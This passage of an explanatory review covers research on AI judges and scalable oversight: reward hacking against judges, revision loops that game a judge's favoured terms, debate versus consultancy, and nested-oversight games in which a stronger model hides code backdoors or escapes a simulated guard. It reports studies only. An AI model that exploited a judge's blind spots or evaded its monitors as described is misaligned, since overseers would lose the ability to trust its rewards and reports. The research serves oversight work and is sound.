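- Judges used in training should be especially robust, because training can exploit their mistakes.
- They should put more effort into actions that could have serious consequences.

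It also recommends using different methods for training and for checking the result. If bad behaviour disappears while a system trains against a judge, the system may have stopped misbehaving or may now misbehave in ways the judge can't detect, and checking with the same judge can't distinguish the two.

According to a remark in the plan, a noisy judge that misses a bad behaviour half the time is probably still good enough to train a system out of it, because the system loses reward the other half of the time. A judge that misses the behaviour every time puts no pressure on the system to stop.

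These are absolute requirements, but the plan doesn't specify how well a judge must meet them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* uses a more concrete test, in which developers train one system with the judge, one on random rewards and one on an answer key, then compare the results. On this test, the judges in Wang's table were barely better than random rewards. But the test requires questions with known answers, and developers mostly want AI judges for questions without them.

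### Revising in response to a judge

A judge can also steer a system without training it, if the system rewrites its answers in response to the judge's complaints. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on three tasks where a program could check the result. When the system answered factual questions, complaints from a judge that didn't have the source material lowered its accuracy from 77% to 73%. Simply telling it to revise lowered accuracy about as much, to 74%. The table shows the other two tasks, which were satisfying constraints such as format, length and keywords, and solving school maths problems.

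| Feedback before one revision | Constraints satisfied | Maths answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 84% | 88% |
| From a judge that couldn't see the task | 70% | 85% |
| From a judge that could see the task | 88% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 69% |
| From a checker that knew what was wrong | 90% | 91% |

When the system revised its answers using complaints from the judge that couldn't see the task, it fixed 90 failed constraints but broke 331 it had already satisfied. When it was told to revise without any complaints, it fixed 98 and broke 56. Repeating the process made the answers worse. On a smaller set of answers, the share of satisfied constraints fell from 85% to 68% over three rounds with the judge that couldn't see the task.

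Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but many judges receive a user's request without the developer's separate instructions. When Kumar and colleagues imitated this by removing only the constraints, the system still lost 8 points. They conclude that the information a judge receives matters more than the choice of judge. But on the maths problems, replacing the informed judge with Claude Haiku 4.5 turned a small loss into a gain of 5.7 points. Their theory is also less well supported than their measurements, since only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard set in advance.

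*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops, most of them for reviewing contracts, in which one AI model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and an AI judge scores the results. In one loop, the rewritten instructions filled every explanation with terms the judge favoured, and the score for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding defects. In another, faulty labels marked correct warnings about missing tax clauses as mistakes, so the loop deleted the rules about tax.

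Wahi concludes that optimisation pushes systems towards an evaluator's errors instead of averaging them out. That fits consistent errors like these, but it is too strong for random ones. His evidence comes from single runs with one family of models, mostly on fewer than 20 cases. Outsiders can't rerun the experiments because the systems are private.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to have people label the system's new answers and retrain the judge on them. This means paying for new labels every round, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

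New labels also let us re-estimate the judge's error rates, but by then the judge may be too inaccurate for a useful correction. In Zhou's experiment, Youden's *J* fell from 0.31 to 0.06 during training. At that level, a 1-point error in the approval rate changes the corrected accuracy by about 17 points. Using the labels alone would be better, since 200 of them would estimate an accuracy of 20% to within about 5.5 points.

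Zhou found a simpler remedy for problems that the judge can solve. When the judge had to write down its own answer before assessing the system's, it approved 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was asked to recompute the answer as part of its assessment. When Zhou trained a system with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the system's answer, wrong approvals stayed at zero. But the remedy needs a capable judge. On programming problems, it made a small judge's scores slightly more misleading. Zhou also tested it only on tasks where two answers are easy to compare, so it may not work for essays or long proofs.

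Wahi's solution is to let fixed rules overrule the judge. A program checks each proposed change, an AI reviewer then assesses it, and the system undoes any change that lowers the measured pass rate. In about 50 rounds, the safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the AI reviewer, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests takes the most computation. In one run, evaluation used about 45 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), while proposing and reviewing the change used about 15,000.

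*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that rule-based checks can make mistakes too, rejecting correct maths answers in unfamiliar formats. Wahi also keeps some test cases out of the loop. On his largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones. He considers this good evidence of real improvement, but the gain on the hidden cases amounts to only two out of 19, and an AI judge scored both groups. Hidden cases can show that a system hasn't memorised the visible ones, but they can't show whether it has improved or learned to exploit the judge's errors.

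Developers can also limit how far training moves a system from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that penalising this movement, measured as KL divergence, had much the same effect as stopping early. Such limits give up some real improvement, and *PIRA* (2025) says they often leave part of a model's potential unused. They are also hard to set, because according to *MONA* (2025) the distance a system has moved is unrelated to how risky it has become. Stopping when the judge starts to fail can also give up accuracy. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge was already approving many more wrong answers before accuracy on the training questions peaked.

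The mathematician could have this problem without training anything herself. Suppose the developers of the proof-writing system had rewarded it for proofs that a judge like hers approved. Its false proofs would tend to be the kind that her judge misses, and the judge might reject only 40% of them instead of 80%. If it still approved 90% of the true theorems, a rejection would leave her theorem 69% likely to be true instead of 53%. An approval would raise the probability from 90% to only 93% instead of 98%. She can't learn which figures apply from her test proofs, because she put the mistakes in them herself. She would need false proofs by the same system, and the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew would be a small start.

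## Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger system?

A judge that is weaker than the system it assesses may still be able to tell good answers from bad ones, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Few people can find the prime factors of 8,633 in their heads, but anyone with a pen can check that 89 × 97 gives the right number. Checking is easier still when someone points out where to look. A mathematician who would need months to check a whole proof might confirm an error in an afternoon if someone told her which step was wrong.

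*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured this advantage in AI models. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of a set of hard problems. When the same models judged those answers, 76% to 91% of their verdicts were right. If they had approved every answer, they would have been right 60% to 74% of the time, so checking added 11 to 28 percentage points.

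But the advantage can disappear. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, although these models were also better critics. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) mentions another study in which models often couldn't show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one. A weak judge will therefore probably need help, and the most capable helpers are usually other AI models that nobody has a strong reason to trust.

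### Consultancy, debate and critique

In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it, sometimes after asking questions. In many experiments, the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. In debate, two equally capable advisers argue for opposing answers. In critique, one model gives an answer and another looks for faults in it.

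In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. They reasoned that lying is a bad strategy if an equally capable opponent can expose the lie. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake, but if the opponent points it out, the judge has to check only that step. In an early experiment on classifying images, a judge with limited information became more accurate when debaters revealed parts of the image.

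Later experiments gave debaters long passages that the judge couldn't read. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about such passages, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In consultancy, by contrast, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

Hiding the passage conveniently imitates a gap in ability, but it also gives debate an advantage that has little to do with checking arguments, because the debaters can quote evidence the judge has never seen. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's lead shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested weak AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Where nothing was hidden, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

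These results suggest that debate is good at giving a judge missing facts, but leave it unclear whether it helps a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning, like the mathematician with the whole proof in front of her.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case with 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to work out a rule from examples and produce a grid of numbers. They checked the programs against hidden tests and the grids against hidden answers. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer.

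Elasky and colleagues compared two setups. In the first, one model, the proposer, answered the problem and a critic agreed or disagreed. The two then exchanged arguments before a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. Neither had to defend a position it had judged false. In the second, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. If 74% of the answers were right, a judge that approved every answer would score only about 0.43.

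The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy. The last column follows from Elasky and colleagues' error counts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems solved alone: debater, judge | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong approvals, as a share of all verdicts | Approvals that were right, with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 16.0% to 8.7% | 89% |
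| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 18.3% to 8.3% | 88% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 27.7% to 18.5% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 13.5% to 13.5% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 13.3% to 14.9% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the gains for the three range from about 7 to 16 points. The small changes for the other two judges could easily be due to chance, though the experiment couldn't rule out gains of up to about 3 to 5 points.

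Where debate helped, the share of verdicts that were wrong approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrong rejections changed little. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections when a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, because approving a wrong answer trains the system to produce more like it.

A large gain from debate didn't guarantee a reliable judge. Opus 4.5 improved the most, but 24% of its approvals were still wrong after a debate, compared with 17% for gpt-oss, which gained nothing from debate. None of the five judges was reliable enough for someone who needed at least 90% of approvals to be right, the mathematician's threshold for building on a theorem.

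### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues found that judges gained from a critic only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

The critic needed to classify answers better than the judge did when the judge saw only the answer. It wasn't enough for the stronger model to be better at checking than at solving, because that was true in all five pairs. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better, so neither critic could add much to the judge's own assessment.

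To find out how the judges used the criticism, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether each judge did any checking of its own. The three judges that gained from debate had done some checking in at least 88% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. For the gpt-oss judge, that share fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate, and for the smaller Qwen judge it fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to treat the critic's claims as testimony and summarise them. No human had tested how reliably Claude Opus labelled the transcripts, but the fall for gpt-oss is too large for a small labelling error to explain.

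One programming problem shows how a critic can help the judge. It asked for a tree diagram in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given number. With three points, that total can't be less than 5, but the proposer's program accepted a total of 3. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples in the problem and approved the program. When a critic explained the minimum, the judge made up a test case that neither debater had tried, and the program failed it.

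On another problem, the gpt-oss critic correctly objected that the proposer's program failed when the input was zero. The judge responded with a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence, even though it could have checked the objection by reading three lines of code.

When debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts without running a judge. The judge is worth keeping if it would catch a mistaken or dishonest critic. But these critics could win by agreeing with a right answer and had no incentive to deceive, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the judges would have resisted a deceptive critic.

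Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. For the three judges that improved, removing the later exchanges left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. With the two Opus models, one round of criticism cost about $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for the full debate. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

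This evidence comes from five pairs of models. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell whether either would be enough without the other. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis, and they tested it only on problems whose answers a computer could check. They suggest that developers label a small sample of their own tasks before using debate, to find out whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

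A less adversarial method may suit very weak judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. Perhaps a judge that can't tell which of two arguments is better can still follow an agreed explanation. But the advisers may agree on something false.

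### Better than what?

Consultancy can be a very easy baseline to beat. When the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, the judge hears only the wrong side in half the cases. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that beating consultancy shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing only the wrong one. In their small experiment, with 100 school maths questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge, consultancy encouraged honesty less than having the judge ignore the adviser altogether.

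Letting the consultant choose its own answer creates a different problem, because a judge can then score well without supervising anything. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the consultant picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In a trial on maths questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge following OpenTrust would be right just as often. But that judge would still believe the consultant if it started lying.

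They therefore recommend measuring how much a method rewards an adviser for telling the truth. Let *p*ₜ be the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the adviser argues for it, and let *p*ₗ be the probability it gives to the false answer when the adviser argues for that instead. The agent score difference is

log *p*ₜ − log *p*ₗ.

If the judge believes an honest adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29, so the adviser gains by being honest. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, which is correct because the adviser gains nothing from honesty.

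This is a better test of supervision than accuracy alone, but it is still comparative. A judge that believed honest advisers with probability 0.2 and liars with probability 0.1 would have a difference of 0.69, more than twice as high, even though it would rarely believe the truth. In a debate where both sides speak at the same time, the two probabilities must add up to 1, so the measure tracks accuracy. Debate did best on this measure among the methods Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried.

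Elasky and colleagues avoided the weakest baseline by using open consultancy, but their results also depend on how well the baseline performs. They judged the larger Qwen pair's debates again with a stronger judge, simpler instructions, or both:

| Judge and instructions | Macro-F1 with consultancy | Macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, original instructions | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Smaller judge, simpler instructions | 0.774 | 0.847 |
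| Larger judge, original instructions | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Larger judge, simpler instructions | 0.820 | 0.839 |

Debate scored about the same in every row. Its lead fell from 14 points to about 2 because the judge's score without debate rose, and the remaining lead could be due to chance. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own tests, which seems to have led the smaller judge to reject correct programs. If a company reported only the 14-point lead, that figure would reflect its poor instructions as much as the effect of debate.

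In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The experimenters arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. This is good evidence that debate helped people overcome false beliefs, but guessing would be right half the time, so few people would want to base an important decision on judges with 57.6% accuracy.

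Combining several people's votes in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may have been due to chance. Using panels of AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. In panels of similar AI judges, a lone correct judge switched to the majority's wrong answer more often than a lone wrong judge switched to the majority's correct one.

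### Judges who already know the AI's answer

People who check an AI system often know what it has said before they begin, and they may also know that it is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied human judges in this position. In their first study, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own answer, talked to an AI model they knew was right most of the time, and then answered again.

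Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by copying its answers.

Half of the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers, much like a one-round debate. The arguments made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but these participants did better on the questions that the model got wrong. Those are the questions that matter for supervision, but there are so few of them that an overall score can hide the improvement.

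The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, showed them GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, and asked them to research each one for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Some participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Some of them could earn $15 for every right answer, so a lack of incentive probably wasn't the problem.

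Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what we already believe. This is plausible, but hard to separate from two other explanations. People may have leaned towards GPT-4 because it is usually right, which is reasonable. The questions it got wrong may also be ones where the easiest evidence to find would mislead even careful, unbiased people.

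Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the 106 participants in the main study, and two of them beat all 106. The group is too small to show that people do better alone, but the result suggests that people would be more useful as judges if they reached their own answers before seeing the AI's. If someone who is right 73% of the time did this with GPT-4, and their errors were independent, they would agree on about 62% of questions, and the shared answer would be right 89% of the time. When they disagreed, GPT-4 would be right only 53% of the time, so those questions would need more work.

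A judge who sees GPT-4's answer first and copies it might be just as accurate, but we would learn almost nothing from her agreement. The 89% figure is probably too high, since questions that are hard for people may also be hard for GPT-4. Still, asking judges to record their own view first takes very little effort.

Earlier results had looked more promising. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to an AI model did better than the model alone or people without it. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on questions of fact, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that people did well partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That is a sensible way to use a model that doesn't know everything people know, but it will help less as models learn more.

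### Wider gaps in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often oversight succeeds when the overseer is weaker. They treated it as a game between a Guard, which does the overseeing, and a Houdini, which tries to escape or mislead it. They rated models with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If *E*ᴳ is the Guard's score at a game and *E*ᴴ is the Houdini's, the Guard wins with probability

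1/(1 + 10^((*E*ᴴ − *E*ᴳ)/400)).

The Guard wins half the time against an equal Houdini, one time in 11 if the Houdini is 400 points ahead at the game, and one time in 101 if it is 800 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues also measured general ability, using Chatbot Arena scores, and worked out how it translated into skill at each game. They then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time would all succeed only 51% of the time. The table shows the estimated success rates when the final system is 400 points ahead of the original overseer in general ability. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time.

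| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberate flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Success rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge that tossed a coin would pick the right side of a single debate half the time. Engels and colleagues contrast their results with the absolute standards for other dangerous technologies. American regulators, for example, require the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year. None of the four games comes near a comparable level of safety.

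These games are simplified, and the models are old. In the wargame, another AI model decided whether the escape had worked, and planning an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often real oversight would fail, but they are more useful for comparing how methods respond to a stronger opponent. In the main debate experiment, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

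Recchia and colleagues offer a less encouraging explanation of that last result. The questions stayed just as difficult, so stronger judges may have known more of the answers. To find out whether debate helps with problems beyond a judge's ability, we would have to make the problems harder as the debaters improve.

### What a safety case needs from the judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a system that developers have trained through debate to be honest. According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument needs debate to supply a reward that we can trust. It also needs assumptions about three other matters:

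- Convergence, meaning whether training actually settles on the behaviour it rewards.
- Exploration, meaning whether the system tries enough different behaviour during training to find the honest strategy.
- Obfuscated arguments, which contain a mistake that nobody can find.

The judge therefore has to make honesty the winning strategy, and high average accuracy may not be enough. If the judge usually sides with the liar on one recognisable kind of question, it has a blind spot like that of the invented judge in the last section, and training may teach the system to lie about those questions.

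Evidence on this is only beginning to appear. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Kenton and others in which training with debate led to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback. In another experiment that year, debate training improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

Even a judge that never makes a mistake can't help if the opponent doesn't know which claim is false. Suppose a debater argues that a very large number is prime by making 1,000 claims, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one claim is false, because only the smaller prime falls within the ranges that need checking. The opponent can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take longer than the age of the universe.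 If the opponent can challenge only one claim, it will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the false claim. The prover still divides the problem into smaller claims, but its opponent, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. Together, these estimates imply that one claim is false, so the argument as a whole fails. If the prover can't tell which claim is false either, it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

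This addresses a weakness in the rules of debate that a more accurate judge wouldn't fix. Debate still needs a good judge to settle the small questions left at the end. The proof also concerns idealised debaters, and Elasky and colleagues say the theory doesn't directly apply to their experiments, which used a different format.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes another way to limit an adviser's influence. A person accepts an AI's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes. If that limit is 50% and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than a 1% chance of passing seven of them. This is an absolute standard, but the person must be able to carry out the checks, and checks of the same argument may well miss the same errors.

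Engineers in other industries might ask for more than an accurate judge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI often come after development has finished, whereas established practice is to use them throughout a system's life to decide how to reduce risks. Developers following that practice would use what they knew about the judge's mistakes when designing the system, and would keep testing the judge after release.

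The mathematician can use the simplest of these methods, critique. She asks the AI model that rejected the lemma to name the step that fails, then spends an afternoon checking it. If the step is wrong, she no longer needs to know how reliable the model is. If the step is fine, the theorem becomes more likely to be true, but how much more depends on how well the model locates mistakes. Suppose that when the model rejects a false theorem, the step it names is wrong 80% of the time. Finding the step sound would then raise the probability that her theorem is true from 53% to 85%, still below her threshold. If that rate were 90%, the probability would be 92%, and she could build on the theorem.
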